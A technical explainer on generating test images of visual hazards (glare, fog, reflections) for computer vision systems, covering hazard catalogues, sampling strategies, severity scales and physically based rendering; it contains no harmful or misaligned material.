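# Producing test images of visual hazards by rendering, simulation and image editing

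## What a hazard catalogue asks for and how a camera forms an image

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images, such as where the road runs, which pixels belong to a pedestrian and how far away the next car is. A visual hazard is a condition in the scene, the air, the optics or the sensor that can make a vision system perform worse. Examples include low sun, fog, a mirror, a dirty windscreen and a dead pixel. To test how a system handles a hazard, engineers need images that show the hazard and the ground truth, which is the correct answer they score the output against. The model or perception system being tested is called the system under test. Some test images are photographs of real hazards, and others are artificial, either rendered from scratch by a computer or made by altering a photograph. Artificial images are useful for testing only if a system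 that fails on them would also fail on the road, and for many hazards that is still an open question.

### A checklist of things that go wrong

The first step in producing test images is to decide which hazards to show. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) provides a checklist for this, drawn up using hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method that safety engineers first used in the chemical industry. Analysts split a system into parts, list the properties of each part, and apply a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", to every property. In a chemical plant, applying "more" to the pressure in a pipe means asking what happens when the pressure exceeds its design value. In a vision system, applying "more" to the intensity of a light source identifies overexposed objects as a hazard.

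The four authors, all at the Austrian Institute of Technology, worked on this for a year with specialists from Siemens, Fraunhofer and Heidelberg. They had 52 properties and 17 guide words, which makes 884 combinations. Some combinations suggested several hazards and others none, and the final list has 947 entries. Every entry follows the same format, as these two (slightly reworded) show:

| Part and property | Guide word | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard |
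|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer the camera than expected | Reflections look larger than expected | "Mirrored scene taken for real" |
| Optics, aperture | Where else | Reflections between lenses project the aperture's outline | Ghosting in the image | The system mistakes the projection for an object |

Neither entry contains a number, so whoever makes the picture decides how near and how large the mirror is and how bright the ghost looks.

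Zendel and colleagues tested whether the listed hazards cause errors in stereo matching, the task of computing distance from two cameras side by side. Specialists outlined the hazards they found in three public datasets, and the team compared the share of wrong pixels inside the outlines with the share in the whole image. For all six algorithms on all three datasets, the share was higher inside the outlines, by a factor of between 1.05 and 2.23. Boxes of the same size at random positions had about the same share of wrong pixels as the full image, so the size of the outlined areas does not explain the difference. The result is believable but modest. Most of the hazards the specialists found were overexposure, underexposure, blank surfaces and hidden objects, which stereo algorithms were already known to handle badly, and the test does not cover most of the catalogue's 947 entries.

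### From the light source to the stored image

Zendel and colleagues based the list on a model in which light carries information from a source, through a medium, off objects and into an observer, where an algorithm processes it. They filed each hazard under the place where it first arises. The same route is a good guide to making artificial images, because a hazard that enters early passes through every later stage.

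For example, a camera might sit behind a windscreen late in the afternoon, with a car some way ahead. The sun is the main light source, and even low in the sky it can be tens of thousands of times brighter than the asphalt, or more. An ordinary sensor can capture a brightness range of only a few thousand to one in a single exposure, so low sun is a problem even before its light interacts with anything.

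In fog, water droplets scatter and absorb part of the light travelling from the car to the camera. The fraction that reaches the camera is called the transmission. The droplets also scatter daylight into the camera's line of sight, which adds a pale haze over the car. Both effects grow with distance, so a car at 20 metres may look nearly normal in a fog that hides another at 100 metres. An even grey film over the whole picture therefore imitates fog poorly. Dust and smoke have similar effects, but they absorb more light and have colours of their own.

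In the next stage, surfaces reflect the light. A matte wall spreads light in all directions, so it looks much the same from anywhere. Polished metal, glass and standing water send a large part of it in one direction, as a mirror does, so the camera records an image of something that is elsewhere. Pedestrians reflected in a shop window and brake lights reflected on wet asphalt are examples. Light may bounce several times before it reaches the camera, so changing one object can alter how its neighbours look.

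The windscreen and lens should bring light from each point of the scene to one point on the sensor, but some light reaches the sensor by unintended reflection or scattering inside the optics. This is called lens flare. An uncoated glass surface reflects about 4 percent of the light that hits it. Coatings greatly reduce this, but two successive reflections of something as bright as the sun still leave visible ghosts, and dirt or scratches spread a haze across the frame. What drivers call glare therefore involves a strong light source, stray light in the glass and a saturated sensor.

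Each pixel on the sensor turns incoming light into electric charge, up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the pixel records its maximum value and the detail is permanently lost. Dark areas are noisy because the number of photons reaching a pixel fluctuates randomly by about the square root of the average. This noise is 1 percent for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons and 10 percent for one that collects 100. The electronics add more noise.

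The camera's processor then fills in the missing colours (each pixel normally measures only one), reduces noise, compresses the brightness range (tone mapping), and usually compresses the file. Before these steps the pixel values are in linear light, meaning proportional to the light received, but afterwards they are not. In a standard sRGB file, a value of 128 out of 255 represents about 22 percent of the maximum light, even though 128 is about half of 255. Adding fog or flare directly to these values therefore gives the wrong amount of light, even with a perfect model of the fog.

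### Glare, fog and dust on the road

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety agency, began a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in reduced visibility, according to its opening document. FSD is a driver-assistance system that perceives the road through cameras alone, while a human driver is supposed to supervise. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a stage that can lead to a recall. The document that opened this stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. It also announces an analysis of six more incidents that may be related.

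The alleged defect concerns Tesla's software for detecting when the cameras' view has degraded. Tesla introduced this software when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software missed common conditions such as glare and airborne particles, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA has raised concerns but has not concluded that there is a defect. It also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

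In fog, a driving system should therefore find the car ahead or, when it cannot, recognise that it cannot and alert the driver in time. An image in which the car is almost invisible can still be a fair test of whether the system recognises the problem and alerts the driver.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, asked Tesla for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for measures such as visibility range or fog density wherever severity varies. It also asked how many examples show fog, glare or airborne dust in the training, validation and test data for two versions of the failsafe software. The answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, but not for those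 about detection distances and example counts. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a recall or of an end to the investigation.

### Why real photographs run short

Collecting such examples is slow because a recording team has to wait for, say, fog, find it on a road with the right traffic, and drive through it safely. The team cannot make the fog denser for the next run, and without a visibility meter it will not know how dense the fog was. Combinations of hazards are even rarer, such as a cyclist in the reflection of low sun on a wet road, seen through a dirty windscreen.

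Each of the stereo datasets lacked most of the relevant hazards. The specialists working with Zendel and colleagues judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to stereo matching. They examined 194 image pairs from KITTI, a well-known set of street scenes, and found 76 of these entries, or about a quarter. Two indoor sets from the Middlebury benchmark contained 57 and 34. Effects of the air, of the sensor and of several light sources acting together were largely absent from all three. The specialists could not tell from the data whether another 106 entries applied, because a finished photograph often does not reveal what caused a blemish.

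Real hazards can also spoil the ground truth. KITTI's distances come from a laser scanner, which has its own difficulties with reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials. The scanner supplied a distance for 45.7 percent of pixels overall but only 37.4 percent inside the outlined hazards, where a tester most needs the ground truth.

The most useful collection of real driving images is ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, which Christos Sakaridis, Dengxin Dai and Luc Van Gool published in 2021. It has 4,006 labelled images, 1,006 taken at night and 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow. The labels assign pixels to 19 classes such as road, car and person. Each image is paired with another of roughly the same view in clear daytime weather, which also helped the annotators label objects that the weather obscured. The pairs let researchers compare a system's results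 in bad and good weather at the same places, and many use ACDC to judge artificial fog, rain and snow. The two images in a pair match only loosely because other cars and pedestrians moved between the two visits. ACDC also has no category for sun glare, dust or camera faults.

### Three ways to make the picture

When a dataset lacks a hazard, Zendel and colleagues suggest using the catalogue entry as "an informal specification for creating a new test case". There are three main ways to create one.

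In rendering, an artist or a program places objects, materials, lights and a virtual camera in a 3D scene, and software computes the image. Physically based rendering does this by simulating how light travels, scatters and reflects. The test generator VITRO, from the same Austrian institute, works with rendered scenes. The software can record what every pixel shows and how far away it is, so it can produce the ground truth along with the image. The tester can also move the sun by two degrees and change nothing else. However, modelling the scene is laborious, and the result may look too clean or too uniform to stand in for a real street.

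Altering a photograph with a physical model keeps the real street. To add fog, a program needs the distance to the object at every pixel to calculate how much of the object's light to remove and how much scattered daylight to add. The original labels usually still apply. But a photograph records only one view under one set of lighting conditions. Errors in the distances also make the fog wrong. If the original was taken in sunshine, its sharp shadows remain under the overcast sky unless someone removes them.

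A generative model trained on a very large number of pictures can edit the photograph instead. The user describes the change in words or marks a region, and the model repaints it. The model may soften the shadows, wet the asphalt and switch on the headlights without anyone having written equations for these effects. However, the tester has less control over the result. The prompt "dense fog" doesn't specify a visibility distance in metres, and the model may remove a pedestrian while repainting the street, which would make the original label wrong.

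Augmentation means changing an existing image, with either a physical formula or a generative model, to show a condition that was absent when the picture was taken.

### Three scores

Studies of these methods use a few standard measures. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) rates a system that assigns a class to every pixel. The score for each class is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the labelled region, divided by the number in at least one of them, and mIoU is the average of these scores. If a system labels 900 car pixels correctly, misses 100 and wrongly labels 200 others as car, its score for cars is 900/1,200, or 0.75. The pixel counts normally cover a whole dataset, so missing one distant pedestrian in fog hardly changes the result.

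Average precision (AP) rates object detectors, which draw boxes around things and give each box a confidence score. Accepting boxes with lower confidence finds more of the real objects (recall rises) but usually adds false alarms (precision falls). AP is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the labelled one by a set amount, often half.

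The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) rates images, without involving the system under test. An image-recognition network named Inception turns each picture into a list of numbers, and one computes the mean μ and the covariance Σ of these lists for two sets of pictures, say real and artificial fog. The distance is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower means more alike. FID compares whole sets, so a low value does not establish that the fog in any single picture is right for the distance of the car in it.

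## From a catalogue entry to measurable scene settings

A catalogue entry describes a hazard in words, but a renderer or an image editor needs numbers. To turn the description into numbers, testers identify the physical cause of the hazard, choose the variables that control it, and limit each variable to the conditions the system will meet in use. They then set severity levels, decide which combinations to turn into images, and record which entry each image represents. Most of these steps require judgement, so two teams can produce very different images from the same entry.

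### Fitting the entry to the task

The CV-HAZOP list covers computer vision in general, so much of it is irrelevant to any one system. Zendel calls adapting the list to a task "concretization" (*Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, 2023). Experts and users of the application first define what the system is for. They then go through the list, which has since grown to 1,470 entries, drop those that do not fit, and rewrite the rest for the application.

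Zendel and colleagues recommend checking, for each entry, whether the situation and its consequences can occur, whether the hazard affects the task, and whether the wording is specific enough. In their stereo matching exercise, the specialists rejected 552 entries as not applicable and made about a fifth of the relevant ones more specific. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues published a full hazard list for stereo vision in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017).

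The general entry for overexposure, for example, is "Light source shines stronger than expected". For a car that has to detect pedestrians, a more specific version is "a low sun behind a pedestrian".

### A low sun behind a pedestrian

The physical cause is sunlight entering the lens while the side of the pedestrian facing the camera is in shade. If the camera shortens its exposure for the bright sky, the pedestrian becomes even darker. If it doesn't, the sky saturates and may hide the pedestrian's outline.

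A poster from the European research project EMC2 lists eight parameters for a light source: number, position, area, spectrum, texture, intensity, beam width and wave properties such as polarisation. For the sun, the tester mainly chooses its position, given as an elevation above the horizon and an azimuth (compass direction). A low sun is dimmer and redder than a high one, so its intensity and colour should follow from the elevation instead of varying separately.

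The word "behind" also needs a definition. If the camera is 1.3 metres above a level road and the pedestrian is 1.75 metres tall, the top of the pedestrian's head is arctan(0.45/10), or about 2.6 degrees, above the horizon from 10 metres away. From 40 metres it is only 0.6 degrees above. A sun at 5 degrees is therefore above the head at both distances and shines straight into the lens. The pedestrian can block the sun and appear as a silhouette only when the sun is almost on the horizon. These are different tests, so the tester should record whether the sun's disc is visible.

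Contrast results from the other settings, so the tester sets how much light the clothing reflects and measures the contrast in the finished image. Contrast can be defined as C = (Lₚ − L_b)/L_b, where Lₚ is the light from the clothing and L_b is the light from the background next to it, both as linear-light values. If the background sends 100 units towards the camera, a dark coat that sends 30 has a contrast of −0.7 and a pale coat that sends 80 has a contrast of −0.2, so pale clothing can be harder to see than dark clothing against this background.

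The following values are illustrative. A stop is a factor of two in the amount of light.

| Variable | Five values |
|---|---|
| Sun elevation | 1°, 4°, 7°, 10°, 13° |
| Sun azimuth relative to the pedestrian | −20°, −10°, 0°, 10°, 20° |
| Distance to the pedestrian | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 m |
| Share of light that the clothing reflects | 5, 20, 35, 50, 65% |
| Exposure relative to the automatic setting | −2, −1, 0, +1, +2 stops |

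In a real project, the ranges would come from the system's requirements. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h that takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops after about 28 metres. It can therefore stop in time if it detects the pedestrian at 30 metres, but not at 10 metres.

Each image should have a record of its settings and the catalogue entries it covers. An image of a backlit pedestrian may cover two entries, because the pedestrian can be underexposed while the sky is overexposed. A control image of the same scene, with the sun behind the camera, shows whether the system would have detected the pedestrian without the hazard.

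Such records are also useful for real photographs. For WildDash, a collection of difficult driving scenes, the Austrian team condensed the catalogue into ten groups of hazards, such as blur, particles and windscreen effects. They rated each hazard in each image as none, low or high and collected more than 15 frames per hazard and level (Murschitz 2018, *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems*). Zendel explains that testers can then calculate how much each hazard lowers a system's performance.

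### Choosing the combinations

A full grid of the values in the table needs 5⁵ = 3,125 images, and that covers one pedestrian in one pose on one street. With ten values per variable, the grid needs 100,000 images.

Pairwise testing, a method from software engineering, needs far fewer images. It requires every value of one variable to appear at least once with every value of each other variable. Five variables form ten pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, which makes 250 combinations to cover. Each image covers ten of them, so at least 25 images are needed. A set of exactly 25 works if the values of each variable are numbered from 0 to 4 and there is one image for every pairing of a number *a* with a number *b* in that range. Each image uses value *a* for the first variable, *b* for the second, and *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b* and *a* + 3*b* for the other three, subtracting 5 from each sum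 until it is below 5.

In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues applied the method at Bosch to a child crossing the road at an intersection. Their model has ten variables, including time of day, fog, road condition and the pedestrian's contrast with the background, and allows 11,520 combinations. One rule, that a wet or icy road always produces reflections, reduces these to 9,216. The software covered all 321 possible pairs of values with 21 tests and all three-way combinations with 73. Twenty-one randomly chosen tests missed about 28 pairs, and 50 still missed about three. The team could also start from existing images of eight scenarios, which covered 175 pairs, and cover the rest with 15 more tests.

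This experiment counted combinations and did not test a vision system. The evidence that one or two factors cause most faults comes from conventional software. A backlit pedestrian may be an exception if the system fails only when the sun's direction, the clothing and the exposure all take unfavourable values. The 25 images above contain a fifth of all three-way combinations, so they would probably miss a failure that needs one particular set of three values. Covering every three-way combination takes at least 125 images.

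Low-discrepancy sampling instead spreads the points so that no large region of the possible settings stays empty. One such method, the Halton sequence, picks elevations at 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8 of the range, or 7°, 4°, 10°, 2.5° and 8.5° here, so each new value falls in a gap between earlier ones or at the edge of the range. The other variables use thirds, fifths, sevenths and elevenths in the same way, usually with some shuffling because the sevenths and elevenths otherwise rise together at the start. With 25 images, the tester tries 25 different elevations instead of five and can stop or continue at any point.

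However, evenly spread samples are still sparse when there are many variables. If the system fails only when all five variables are in the upper half of their ranges, the failure region is 1/32 of the space, and a set of 25 images will include, on average, fewer than one from that region. Pairwise testing suits variables with a few distinct values, such as road surface, and low-discrepancy sampling suits continuous ones, such as angle and distance.

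Testers can measure the effect of a single variable by holding the others fixed. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a dataset of 105,500 artificial images of German traffic signs, supports such tests with physically correct lighting whose parameters can be changed individually.

### VITRO

More than a decade ago, the Austrian Institute of Technology automated most of this procedure in its test generator VITRO. As Zendel, Herzner and Murschitz describe it, a domain model lists the objects that can occur, their shapes and surfaces, the rules for their size and position, and the background, lighting, climate and cameras. Testers then select the relevant catalogue entries, which VITRO either adds as further constraints or looks for in the scenes it generates.

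Low-discrepancy sampling supplies the values for each 3D scene. Before rendering, VITRO groups similar scenes by properties such as how much of an object is visible, and keeps a representative of each group. It renders these with their ground truth, which the tester compares with the system's output.

In *An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing*, Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues used this approach on a prototype that detects other aircraft from a camera on a small plane. The system's requirements limited the scenes to altitudes of 200 to 2,000 metres, speeds of 100 to 200 km/h, and daylight without rain. Each scene combined up to three flying objects, chosen from six types, with one of six skies and one of three kinds of ground. The situations included a head-on approach and an overtaking aircraft.

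The team wrote the rules, such as that an aircraft cannot fly backwards, in a form that a constraint solver could check. The generator drew a sample, checked it with the solver, and tried again if it broke a rule. After a set number of failures, the solver produced a valid scene itself. If it could not, the rules contradicted each other.

The tests led to nine observations about the detector. For example, it often mistook parts of a city for aircraft, and it never detected a flock of geese because its noise filter removed small objects. It also had trouble with slow objects, so the team searched several gigabytes of real video for one. They found a hovering drone that caused the same error, in a segment nobody had previously considered critical.

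Murschitz and colleagues say they verified eight of the nine observations, but the evidence is uneven. Real footage showed that clouds caused little trouble, that houses triggered false alarms, and that the drone was difficult. For several other observations, including the one about head-on approaches, the team had no matching footage and reasoned from how the detector works, so these failures are plausible but not confirmed in flight.

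The city scenes also caused fewer false alarms once the team added atmospheric haze. The original images may have been harder than real ones, because real air and limited depth of field make the ground look softer. The team recommends adjusting artificial images until the system behaves as it does on real ones. The final check then requires different real footage, because agreement with the footage used for the adjustment is weak evidence.

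A hazard test can also rule out a suspected problem. EMC2's *VITRO* poster describes a system that inspects the shape of production parts in free fall. Reflections and materials did not affect its accuracy, but complex shapes did.

### What a severity level means

Many robustness tests don't use physical units. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, established the practice of applying each corruption, such as blur, noise or artificial fog, at levels 1 to 5. Each level is a software preset, for example a particular blur width.

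Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much these levels change an image. They applied them to photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and compared the results with the originals. One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the squared differences between pixels. Lower values mean a larger change:

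| Corruption (PSNR in decibels) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Elastic distortion | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

The steps between levels are uneven, and a higher level is sometimes milder than a lower one. Frost is milder at level 4 than at level 3, and elastic distortion is much milder at level 3 than at level 1. By this measure, even the weakest fog changes an image more than the strongest blur. LPIPS, a measure based on features that a neural network extracts, ranks them in the opposite order. Becker and colleagues therefore offer the measurements as descriptions of the levels, not as a new scale of difficulty. The measures also require a clean original, so a tester cannot use them to find which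 level matches a photograph of real fog.

The taxonomy in the same paper classifies each corruption by its main cause and its main visible effect. The causes are the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing, and data transfer or other system faults. Defocus, motion and noise reduction can all blur an image, but defocus blur depends on distance and aperture, while motion blur depends on speed and exposure time. A system that handles one kind of blur may fail on another, so "blur, level 3" is not enough to specify a test.

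Measuring severity in physical units makes it possible to compare test images with real conditions. For fog, the usual unit is the meteorological optical range, the distance at which contrast falls to 5 percent. A value of 100 metres can come from a roadside instrument or from the system's stated operating limits. The difficulty of the image also depends on the distance to the pedestrian.

*CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) combines several approaches in a test for systems that count people in crowds. It has 23 corruptions at three levels. Low light uses exposure factors of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Motion blur length depends on the typical spacing between heads, so the strongest blur is about 4 pixels long in one dataset and 8 in another where people appear farther apart. Hasan and Peng also reviewed sample images to check that the labelled heads were still visible.

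For rain and snow, Hasan and Peng compared labelled photographs of real weather with clear ones and picked two statistics that distinguished them, which were contrast and colour saturation for rain, and brightness and saturation for snow. At each artificial level, these statistics had to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images. This rules out weather that is far too strong or too weak, but an image could pass with badly shaped raindrops or none at all. Hasan and Peng point out that the check does not show that models would rank the same way in real weather. The levels correspond to streak densities of 300, 600 and 900, not to rainfall in millimetres per hour.

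*Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) replaces the few fixed levels with a nearly continuous scale. Its tool adds fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness or darkness to a photograph at strengths from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 2.5 points. For each image, the tool records the lowest strength at which the detector's result differs from its result on the original, then averages these strengths over all images. It tests the strengths in order because a detector that fails at one strength may recover at a higher one.

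On 100 photographs, the Faster R-CNN detector reached an average strength of 71.9 percent over the seven conditions before failing, and three other detectors reached between 39.6 and 43.5 percent. Faster R-CNN's average for fog was 70 percent, which Pettersen and Zhu interpret as the limit beyond which failure can be expected. Because this is an average, the detector failed on some images at lower strengths, so 70 percent is not a safe limit. The tool also checks only the object that the detector recognises best, so it can miss a pedestrian who disappears while a nearby car remains visible.

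The scale has faults. The confidence of all four detectors dropped suddenly at rain strengths of about 40 and 60 percent. With snow, it fell sharply between 0 and 2.5 percent and then gradually recovered. Because every detector reacted at the same points, Pettersen and Zhu attribute the jumps to the software that draws the weather. They add that strengths must be matched to visibility and rainfall before the thresholds are useful in practice.

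### Entries that resist translation

Many entries describe something as larger, closer or faster "than expected", which cannot be turned into numbers until someone states what the system's designers expected. The system's requirements often specify this, as in the aircraft test. Other entries name an extreme that almost never occurs, such as "Object has no texture". Almost every surface has some texture, and whether the camera records it depends on distance, resolution and noise. A tester can set a contrast threshold below which a surface counts as having no texture, but the choice is partly arbitrary.

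A single image cannot show effects that depend on time. A flickering light may look on in one frame and off in the next, depending on when each exposure starts, so the test needs a sequence of images and the shutter timing.

The hardest entries to translate are those whose settings depend on the algorithm being tested. In stereo matching, a railing with identical bars is a hazard because the algorithm may match a bar in one image to the wrong bar in the other. If the bars are 20 pixels apart, an algorithm that searches over 60 pixels finds several equally good matches, while one that searches over 15 finds at most one. Similarly, the aircraft detector treated any object that covered most of the image as background, so it could miss a nearby hot-air balloon. How close the balloon must be depends on the detector's design, so testers would have to determine the distance again for a different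 detector.

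## Rendering whole scenes, mirrors and glass

Once a tester has chosen settings such as the sun's elevation, a physically based renderer can compute the image. Game engines approximate how light behaves to save time, and their approximations tend to fail at effects that matter in hazard tests, such as a reflection in a window.

### The rendering equation

James Kajiya published the equation behind physically based rendering in 1986. *The Power of Light* (2026), which examines lighting in artificial training images, gives it in this form:

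L_o(x, ω_o) = L_e(x, ω_o) + ∫_Ω f_r(x, ω_i, ω_o) L_i(x, ω_i) (n · ω_i) dω_i

Here x is a point on a surface, say a pedestrian's coat, and ω_o is the direction from there to the camera. L_o is the light leaving the point in that direction, which determines the pixel's value. L_e is the light the surface itself emits, which is zero for a coat and large for a headlamp.

The integral adds up the light arriving from every direction ω_i in the hemisphere Ω above the surface. L_i is the amount arriving from one direction. The function f_r, the bidirectional reflectance distribution function (BRDF), describes how strongly the surface reflects light from that direction towards the camera. The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the surface normal n, the line at right angles to the surface. It accounts for slanting light spreading over a larger area, and is one half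 at 60 degrees from the normal.

L_i is hard to compute because the light reaching each surface depends on the light leaving the others. Finding how much light the coat receives from a nearby wall, for example, requires solving the same equation at the wall. The equation also assumes clear air, so fog needs extra terms.

### Path tracing and its noise

Path tracing estimates the integral by random sampling. The software follows a ray from the camera through a pixel to the nearest surface, picks a random direction there, follows it to the next surface, and continues until the path reaches a light or the software ends it. After N such paths, the estimate is

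L_o ≈ L_e + (1/N) Σ f_r L_i (n · ω_k) / p(ω_k),

where ω_k is the direction that path k took and p is the probability density of choosing it. Dividing by p stops frequently chosen directions from counting too much.

The estimate is correct on average, but its error varies randomly from pixel to pixel, which makes the image grainy. If one path's result has variance σ², the average of N independent paths has variance σ²/N, so its typical error is σ/√N. Halving the grain therefore takes four times as many paths, and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

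Small, bright lights make this worse. The sun covers only about one part in 90,000 of the hemisphere, so random directions almost always miss it. Renderers therefore also send a ray straight towards the sun at each bounce to check whether anything blocks it. That doesn't help with sunlight reflected onto the road by a glass façade, because the renderer can't determine in advance which part of the glass to aim at. These patches of reflected light stay grainy for a long time, and a noise filter may smear them, so a tester who wants them as a hazard should inspect them closely.

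*The Power of Light* describes a pipeline that took about 2.5 minutes to produce a high-quality image of one object. With less demanding settings, it took about 15 seconds to produce an image of several objects.

### What game engines leave out

Games need at least 30 images per second, so their engines mostly use rasterisation. The engine projects each triangle of the scene onto the image, keeps the nearest surface at each pixel, and shades it using the lights that shine on it directly. It has to approximate light that bounces between surfaces separately, for example by darkening corners (ambient occlusion) or by calculating indirect light in advance and storing it. *Uni-Gaussians* (2025) reports that rendering an image of a street scene reconstructed from recordings took 0.667 seconds with ray tracing and 0.008 seconds with rasterisation.

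According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), several robot simulators simplify further by using an idealised pinhole camera, and generic materials can remove the texture and reflectance cues of real surfaces.

The same software can render images by different methods, so testers should record the rendering mode along with the scene settings. *ENACT* (2025), for example, used NVIDIA's Isaac Sim both for path-traced images and for a plainer version with reflections, ambient light and ambient occlusion switched off.

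### What the scene must contain

For a hazard test, the scene's geometry has to include objects outside the camera's view, because they cast shadows and appear in reflections. Surfaces need a BRDF that changes correctly with angle.

The sky needs its true range of brightness. The sun's disc is roughly 100,000 times as bright as a white cloud, so a window that reflects 8 percent of the sun's light still saturates the camera. If the sky comes from an ordinary photograph, the sun is no brighter than the cloud, so its reflection is a dull grey spot. *Synscapes*, a set of 25,000 path-traced street scenes by Wrenninge and Unger (2018), uses physical values for the sun and sky and also simulates scattering in the lens.

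Most renderers describe colour with three numbers, but Stanford's ISETAuto simulator stores lights and surfaces as full spectra (*ISETAuto*, 2021). Full spectra matter because two paints that match in daylight can look different under a street lamp, and a camera's colour filters differ from the human eye. These differences seem to matter little for detecting cars. In *Neural Network Generalization*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) trained and tested detectors on ISETAuto images with three kinds of colour filter, and average precision (AP) stayed between 0.786 and 0.795. They suggest that the result may differ for traffic lights.

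ISETAuto computes the light that reaches the sensor before it simulates the sensor itself, so a tester can change the camera without changing the scene. Liu and colleagues raised average precision (AP) from 0.71 to 0.79 by setting the exposure mainly from the area in front of the car instead of from the whole image, which included the bright sky.

### A pedestrian in a shop window

These details matter for reflections, for example. Suppose a car waits at a T-junction with its camera facing a shop window 10 metres ahead. A pedestrian stands 3 metres to the right of the camera and 1 metre ahead of it. The pedestrian is arctan(3/1), or about 72 degrees, off the camera's axis, so a camera that covers 45 degrees to each side can't capture them directly.

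An object reflected in flat glass appears as far behind the pane as it is in front. The pedestrian is 9 metres in front, so the reflection appears 9 metres behind the glass, which is 19 metres ahead of the camera and 9 degrees to the right (arctan(3/19)). It looks like a person standing inside the shop. A stereo camera would also measure about 19 metres, because the reflection appears at the same point in space from both viewpoints.

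For a perfect mirror, the BRDF is zero except for a single incoming direction. The integral then reduces to L_o = R·L_i, where R is the share of light that the surface reflects, and the path tracer simply follows the mirrored ray to the pedestrian. Glass also lets light through from the shop, so

L_o = R·L_pedestrian + (1 − R)·L_shop,

ignoring the little that the glass absorbs. R depends on the angle. A single pane with a refractive index of 1.5 reflects about 8 percent of the light that hits it head-on, 15 percent at 60 degrees from the normal and 54 percent at 80 degrees. Windows along the side of a street, which a driver sees at a shallow angle, can therefore act almost like mirrors.

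The pane at the T-junction reflects about 8 percent of the light that reaches it. If the pedestrian's coat sends 1,000 units of light towards the glass and the dark shop sends 20, the camera receives 80 units from the coat and about 18 from the shop, so the false pedestrian is clearly visible. If the shop is lit and also sends 1,000 units, the reflection adds 80 units to the shop's 920 and is only faintly visible. The lighting inside the shop is therefore one of the variables in the test.

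Sampling noise also affects the pedestrian's image, because many path tracers choose at random whether a path reflects off the glass or passes through it. With 100 paths per pixel, only about eight reach the pedestrian, and that number varies by about a third from pixel to pixel. With 10,000 paths per pixel, it varies by about 3 percent.

#### Labelling the reflection

A renderer normally labels each pixel with the nearest surface, which here is the window. The ground truth then contains no pedestrian there, so the test counts a false alarm if a detector reports one. To label the reflection as well, the renderer can follow the reflected ray, save the identity of the object it hits, and record how much of the pixel's light comes from that object. Alternatively, the tester can render the scene with and without the pedestrian and subtract one image from the other in linear light to find where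 the reflection is and how strong it is.

Some collections of real photographs make a similar distinction. *Towards Reflected Object Detection* (2024) marks each labelled object in its 21,059 images as real or reflected. Most of the older datasets listed in *3DRef* (2024) outline the mirror or the glass, which isn't enough to score whether a detector mistakes a reflected pedestrian for a real one.

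Whether a detector should report a reflected person depends on the task. A system that counts people in a gym should ignore reflections, and *Detecting Reflections by Combining Semantic and Instance Segmentation* (2019) reports that wall mirrors there can cause false detections "on the order of 100%". For a car, a reflection in a shop window may be the only sign of a pedestrian the camera can't see directly, and it is useful as long as the system doesn't place that person inside the shop. If reflected pedestrians have a separate label, detections of them can be scored according to the requirements of the task.

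#### When the reflection goes missing

Many game engines use screen-space reflections, which are built from pixels already drawn. At the T-junction, those pixels don't include the pedestrian, so the engine usually falls back on a stored picture of the surroundings, which typically doesn't include moving people. The window still looks glossy, but the false pedestrian is missing, so the system passes without being tested on the hazard.

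Surfaces facing away from the camera cause the same problem. If a pedestrian in view has their back to the camera, the window should reflect their face, which the engine hasn't drawn. For flat glass, a second rendering from the mirrored camera position handles both cases. Ray tracing does too, if the engine traces the complete scene rather than a simplified copy. A quick check is to put a brightly coloured object outside the camera's view and see whether it appears in the glass.

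*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies. It uses "false confidence" for cases where a simulator is milder than reality and hides failures. The opposite error is a false alarm, when a system fails because of a flaw in the simulation.

### Weather presets that look alike

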